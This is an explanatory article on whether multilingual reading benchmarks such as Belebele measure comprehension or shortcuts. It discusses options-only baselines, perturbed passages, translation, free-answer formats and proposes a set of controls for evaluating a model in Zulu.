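Most of ELECTRA's options-only scores on other tests are close to chance or below it. If it had learned to work out the question and answer it from general knowledge, it should have done better. Its scores of 21.4% and 18.3% on nearly 3,000 COSMOSQA questions are too low to be bad luck, so some feature that marks right answers in one dataset must mark distractors in COSMOSQA. When the question was included, the model trained on RACE++ scored 54.0% on COSMOSQA, so its general knowledge did carry over. For these reading tests, the old explanation that options-only success comes mostly from the habits of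 each dataset's writers seems largely right.

But ELECTRA has only 340 million parameters and was trained on thousands of items with the answers supplied. A model like GPT-5 gets no such training and has far more knowledge, so it might rely less on patterns in how test writers word the options and more on inferring the question from them. Options-only scores for such models on RACE would test this, but none seem to have been published.

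*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* describes a newer experiment on how much the options help a model that has the passage. The model gets four RACE questions on one passage and a shared list of all 16 options, so each question keeps its own distractors and gains the options written for the other three. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 92.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 89.5% to 63.7%. The weaker model had evidently gained a lot from having only four candidates to choose from. Still, the drop doesn't measure cheating, because ruling out three options with the help of the passage involves some reading.

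### What this means for Belebele

There seems to be no published options-only score for a language model on Belebele either. The closest result is the bag-of-words classifier's best score of 28%.

Guessing the question should also be harder there than on ARC. The options "food supply", "hiding spaces", "finding mates" and "flight speed" suggest a question about a flying animal, but they give little hint that it asks what folding the wings back increases. The odd one out is probably "flight speed", which is a wrong answer.

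A model that guesses that an ARC item asks for a renewable resource can answer it from the options. Guessing that a Belebele item asks what the passage does *not* mention does not help, because the model still lacks the passage. The passage-free score, for which the model sees the question and options, is therefore a rough ceiling on what it can gain by reconstructing questions. A Belebele options-only score close to the passage-free score would suggest that the options themselves reveal the answers.

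A benchmark can still contain shortcuts even if models score at chance when they see only the options. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* using SNLI, a set of sentence pairs where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other. They built two versions with a trivial giveaway visible only to a model that sees both sentences. Models that saw part of the input failed, while a model that saw all of it could get every item right without understanding anything. Word overlap between passage and option is a giveaway of this kind, so an options-only test cannot detect it.

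## Which experiments separate reading from heuristics, and what have they found?

Withholding part of an item shows what a model can do without that part, but not how it answers when it sees the whole item. To test that, a researcher can keep the item complete, change one thing in it and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

Experiments can separate reading from surface heuristics by changing a test item and checking whether the model's answer changes. If the tester rewrites a sentence of the passage so that another option becomes right, a model that reads should switch to that option, while a model using a heuristic may not. A model that reads should keep its answer if the tester reorders the options or adds an irrelevant sentence that repeats the question's words, though either change can alter the answer of a model using a heuristic.

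In the insect question, folding the wings back gives insects more hiding spaces. A tester could replace the sentence that says so with "This makes them quicker in the air". Or the tester could leave it alone and add "Some birds have the ability to fold their wings back, which increases their flight speed". Three strategies would then give these answers:

| Passage | Reading | General knowledge or memory | Sentence matching |
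|---|---|---|---|
| Original | hiding spaces | hiding spaces | any of the four |
| Rewritten sentence | flight speed | hiding spaces | any of the four |
| Added sentence | hiding spaces | hiding spaces | flight speed |

Sentence matching is the overlap rule that starts from the passage sentence most similar to the question. The rewritten sentence avoids the words "flight" and "speed" because a program that matches words could otherwise respond to the change too.

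When a test uses rewritten passages, a model should get credit for a question only if it answers both versions correctly. Random guessing on four-option questions earns that credit 6.25% of the time. A model that picks the same option whatever the passage says earns none, because the right option differs between the versions.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues built a test of this kind for BERT-type models. In a question asking which of two films came out earlier, they changed "earlier" to "later". For questions about who a pronoun refers to, they inserted a new sentence by hand in 100 passages. The sentence changed the right answer but left the old one in the text, which catches a model that just picks the most frequent name. They also estimated how much each word contributed to the model's choice. They counted a model as reasoning as expected only if it answered both the original and the changed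 version correctly and the relevant words contributed more than the others.

### Changing the text

In the best-known early experiment, Jia and Liang (2017) added to SQuAD passages a sentence that resembled the question but left the right answer unchanged. The average F1 score of sixteen published models fell from 75% to 36%. Si and colleagues (2021) ran a similar experiment on multiple choice, altering RACE passages and also replacing the distractors with new ones, some of them taken from the passage. The best models of the time lost accuracy under every type of change.

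These researchers designed their changes to fool models, so the results don't show how often a model would fail on ordinary text. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, instead used edits that people had made to Wikipedia for other reasons. They replaced SQuAD's passages, which come from Wikipedia, with other versions of the same paragraphs from its edit history, and kept only the questions whose answers still appeared in the text.

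Sixteen older models fine-tuned on SQuAD lost at most about 3% of their score. The researchers then collected the questions that these models got wrong after an edit, including 234 from the first version of SQuAD, and gave them to newer models. A reply counted as correct if it contained the expected answer.

| Model | Original passage | Edited passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92.3% | 81.6% |
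| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.0% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.6% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 82.1% | 68.4% |

The newer models were not used in the selection, so their losses show that the edits affect more than one family of models. But the table provides little evidence about heuristics. In a similar sample of 210 edited passages that had misled the older models, human annotators judged that a reader could still find the answer in 86%. If the same proportion holds for the 234 questions, about 14% of them no longer have a findable answer, and none of the falls in the table is larger than that.

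A second paper by the same three researchers, *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025), tested whether models do better on text that resembles their training data. The researchers used eight open models whose training data is public, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured how similar each edited passage was to the Wikipedia text in that data, and left out every question that the model could answer without the passage. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Olmo 2 7B scored 71.1% on the passages closest to its training data and 12.5% on the least similar ones. People's accuracy on the same material did not consistently fall as similarity decreased.

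A score of 12.5% on yes-or-no questions is far below guessing, probably because the test included only questions the model had already failed without the passage. If it ignored the passage and repeated its earlier answer, it would be wrong nearly every time. So it seems to have mostly ignored the unfamiliar passages and mostly used the familiar ones. The exact figure is uncertain because few edits change a paragraph that much, so the lowest group may have contained only a handful of questions.

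The same may happen on Belebele, because a model that has seen one of its public passages in training may find that passage easier to use.

Invented passages keep models from answering from prior knowledge, but a lower score on them than on a factual benchmark may only mean that the invented set is harder. *MemoReason* (2026) addresses this by filling the same templates with either real or invented facts, which keeps the document structure and question logic the same. Models do worse on the invented versions, which suggests that some of their accuracy on real documents comes from facts learned in training.

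A simpler version of this test is to change the numbers in exam questions. Deußer and colleagues call this the decisive test of whether Jev memorised answers to MMLU's calculation questions, but left it for future work.

### Changing the language

In the test described earlier, Bandarkar and colleagues machine-translated Belebele's items into English, which raised the average score of Llama-2-chat 70B by 13 points and closed a little over a third of the gap to its score on the original English. Translation helped noticeably in 68 of the 91 languages, none of them among those with the most text online. However, the share of languages in which the model reached 70% was 2.2% with or without translation.

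The gain shows that the model was limited by its knowledge of the language, but not how it answers once the text is in a language it knows. Suppose a model scores 60% in English only by matching words and using general knowledge. In Zulu it can do neither, so it scores about 25%. After translation it can do both again, and its score returns to nearly 60%. A model that reads carefully would show the same pattern.

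Translating only part of each item would be more informative. Belebele has the same items in every language, so a tester can combine a passage in one language with a question and options in another. FLORES also has the passages in 83 languages that Belebele lacks, and Bandarkar and colleagues point out that testers could ask English questions about those too.

*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) uses such a design. The questions are always in English, and the article is in the language under test. The model also answers the same questions with no article, and the difference between the two scores is the context gain. Here is how that would work on Belebele, with invented numbers:

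| | Zulu passage, English question | No passage, English question | Context gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| Model 2 | 45% | 28% | 17 points |

Model 1 has the higher score, but Model 2 benefits more from the Zulu text. The design cannot exclude all heuristics, because a model that cannot read Zulu can still match a name or a number in the passage with one in the English options.

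### Changing the answer format

A tester can ask the same questions with and without options and compare the scores. Without options, a model cannot rule out distractors, look for the odd one out or guess correctly a quarter of the time.

The results differ between models. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, used 300 questions from bAbI, a set of very short texts of simple invented facts. Each question requires combining three facts, and the researchers added two irrelevant ones. The multiple-choice version had five options, the last being "Something else", so guessing would score 20%. The researchers also checked by hand whether the models' written reasoning was correct.

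| Model | Short answer | Multiple choice | Correct reasoning in multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 79.0% | 74.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.7% | 30.0% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.7% | 59.0% | 66.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 36.3% | 39.3% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.7% | 20.7% | 28.3% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo reasoned correctly on more than half of the multiple-choice items but chose the right option on only 30%, so its accuracy understates how well it understood the texts. Llama 3.2 1B scored at chance with options and well above zero without them, probably because small models have trouble matching an answer to its letter. The other three models' scores with and without options differed by at most about five points.

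In other studies the options help. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) tests comprehension of long recordings, which resembles reading comprehension except that the passage is spoken. It asked five commercial models the same questions with and without answer options and marked the free answers against a rubric. The models did well in both formats in 21% of cases, failed both in 15%, succeeded only with options in 19% and succeeded only without them in 6%. In the remaining 39%, the free answers were partly right. Leaving those aside, the models failed to produce the answer in nearly half of the cases where they succeeded in multiple choice.

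Distractors can mislead a model that knows the answer, as in the 6%. All five models answered one item correctly in free response, but four of them then preferred a more dramatic distractor.

Damaging a model also seems to harm its ability to recognise an answer less than its ability to produce one. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tested models after pruning, which removes some of their weights to make them smaller. The models lost 5% of the performance they could lose in multiple choice and 21% in free answers. Replacing the distractors with answers spelled more like the right one lowered multiple-choice accuracy before pruning from 90.0% to 85.0%, but pruning then caused about the same loss as it had with the easier distractors.

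#### Extractive questions in 306 languages

The main alternative to Belebele for testing reading in many languages is *MultiWikiQA* (Smart, 2025), a set of extractive questions about Wikipedia articles in 306 languages. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote questions with answers that appear word for word in the article, then reworded the questions without seeing the article to make word matching harder. Smart tested six models in 261 of the languages. Average F1 scores were 55.8% for Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters, instruction-tuned), 52.4% for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and 20.2% for XLM-R.

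A random stretch of a long article would score close to zero, so these numbers are easier to interpret than a Belebele score of 30%. But a model that barely knows a language could still use heuristics, such as finding the sentence that contains a name from the question and copying the only date in it. The rewording makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, because names and numbers usually stay the same. In the quality check, 156 volunteers rated how natural the questions sounded in 30 languages, but they didn't check whether the answers were right.

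MultiWikiQA and Belebele rank models differently. XLM-R averaged a higher score than Llama 2 70B on Belebele in 2023, but on MultiWikiQA it averaged far below Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than Llama 2 70B. These results don't isolate the effect of format, because the passages, languages, Llama models and amount of XLM-R training also differ.

A cleaner experiment would ask a model Belebele's own questions without the answer options. Researchers would have to reword some questions, drop any that ask which of four things the passage does not mention, and judge free-form answers in many languages.

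#### The fall from 78% to 38%

For *Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, January 2026), native speakers wrote about 7,500 question-and-answer pairs in English and 15 African languages, each about a picture of something such as a local dish or a monument. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78% on the English questions with four options and 38% without options. People sometimes cite this drop as evidence that multiple-choice scores are inflated.

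The figures are accurate, but this test has no passages. It measures whether a model can recognise and name something in a picture. The lower score therefore shows a lack of cultural knowledge rather than a failure to read.

Guessing explains less than half of the gap. If Gemini knew 38% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would score 38 + 62/4, or about 54%, with options. The other 24 points must come from something else. The model may have ruled out some distractors or recognised a name that it could not have produced. GPT-4o mini, another language model, marked the free answers and may have been too strict. *Why models can't answer if the question is about Africa* (2026), a news article from MBZUAI, the university where several of the researchers work, overstates the role of guessing when it attributes the gap to lucky guesses.

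Answer options also help weaker models more. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that options raised accuracy on news questions by an average of 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 for GPT-4o mini. We would expect this if guessing matters, because a model that knows less has more questions left to guess on.

### Comparing tasks

If Belebele measures reading, scores on it should correlate with scores on other tests of language understanding, and they do. Across 15 languages and the three small fine-tuned models, Bandarkar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 with XNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The link mentioned earlier between Jev's scores on Belebele and on the topic test SIB-200 holds across 117 language varieties.

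These correlations are good evidence that Belebele scores depend on how well a model knows a language. They are poor evidence of careful reading, because a model that only matches words has to know the words too. These invented scores illustrate the problem:

| How well the model knows the language | Topic test | Belebele, careful reader | Belebele, word matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 92% | 95% | 60% |
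| Partly | 75% | 70% | 45% |
| Barely | 30% | 35% | 28% |

The careful reader and the word matcher both have a perfect rank correlation with SIB-200, the topic test. A few key words are often enough to tell that a text is about sport, so a high correlation with this test is particularly easy to get without careful reading.

The scores themselves are more informative than the correlation. The OPT models described earlier could often name the topic of a foreign-language text, but they scored little better than chance on Belebele. Answering Belebele's questions must therefore take more than recognising a topic, though the missing skill could be either reading or a grasp of the answer format.

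Tonja and colleagues ran two text-only tests alongside their picture questions, an African version of XNLI and the exam questions of AfriMMLU. For several models, the two text tests correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with the picture questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13 and 11 points lower on the text tests in African languages than in English, but only 2 points lower on the picture questions. Both text tests depended heavily on the language, which would explain why they correlated with each other.

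#### Does the model know the words?

Asking for the meanings of single words measures knowledge of a language more directly. *ChiKhaPo* (Chang and Bafna, 2025) builds such tests from existing dictionaries. In the simplest, the model translates a word into English, such as Malay *ujan*, "rain". The scoring accepts synonyms and other forms of the right word. This test covers 2,746 languages, more than twenty times as many as Belebele, because it needs only a word list.

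Knowing words seems to be closely linked to reading, though the two are not the same. Across the languages with both scores, word translation into English correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the model's sentence translation into English, and the correlation was 0.77 for translation from English. The six models that Chang and Bafna tested, all open and with at most 13 billion parameters, also scored higher when they saw the word in a sentence.

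Another of their tests counts how many words of a sentence a model translates correctly. It uses an extended version of FLORES, so a tester could estimate how many words of each Belebele passage a model knows, then check whether it answers more questions correctly on passages where it knows more words. If a model knows most of the words but scores 25%, something other than vocabulary is holding it back, while a model that knows almost none and scores 40% is probably getting the answers from something other than the text.

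ChiKhaPo's word tests rely on dictionaries, the largest of which has many errors in some languages. The tests also ignore grammar, so a model that gets the words for "dog", "man" and "bites" right may still misidentify who bit whom.

### Controls for one evaluation

Suppose a tester has one model and its Belebele score in Zulu, and wants to know what the score rests on. These controls use the same model, scoring method and questions throughout:

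| Control | Result that suggests reading | Result that suggests something else |
|---|---|---|
| Run the questions in English | A high score, so the model can do the task and a low Zulu score reflects its Zulu or the translation | A score near 25%, which points to the format, the scoring or a weak model |
| Reorder the options | The model keeps choosing the same text | The model keeps choosing the same letter, a position bias |
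| Remove the passage | The score falls to about 25% | The score stays up, because of general knowledge, memory or giveaways in the options |
| Run the word-overlap rules as a program | The rules score about 25%, so matching alone cannot explain a higher score | The rules score as well as the model |
| Ask in English about the Zulu passage, with and without it | A large context gain | Almost no gain, so the model gets little from the Zulu text |
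| Add an irrelevant sentence that echoes the question | The answers stay the same | The model moves to the option that the new sentence mentions |
| Rewrite a sentence so that another option becomes right | The model gets both versions right far more often than 6% of the time | The model repeats its old answer |
| Ask for a free answer | The score roughly matches the multiple-choice score after correcting for guessing | A much lower score, which points to help from the options, or to a model that writes Zulu badly |
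| Test the words of the passages | The model knows many of them and does better on passages it knows well | The model knows few of them, or knowing them makes no difference |

The first five experiments need no text beyond Belebele's existing English and Zulu questions, so a tester should start with them. Some results, such as the passage-free score and the overlap-rule scores, have to be interpreted together because removing the passage does not test for word matching. The overlap rules cover only the simplest forms of matching, so a model could outscore every rule by combining several weak cues.

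Rewriting the passages takes the most work. A fluent Zulu speaker has to write them without using the words of the newly correct option, and other Zulu speakers should answer both versions to confirm that the change is clear. But 200 questions would be enough for a useful result. A guesser would get both versions right on 6.25% of them, with a standard error of 1.7 points, so a model that scores 10% is above chance.

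The tester should also run the rewritten passages in English. If a model follows the changes in English but not in Zulu, it can read but does not know enough Zulu. If it follows them in neither language, its English score probably depends heavily on general knowledge or word matching. If the tester has time for only one of the more laborious controls, it should be this one, because a model can't pass it by remembering the original answer, knowing about insects or always choosing the same letter.
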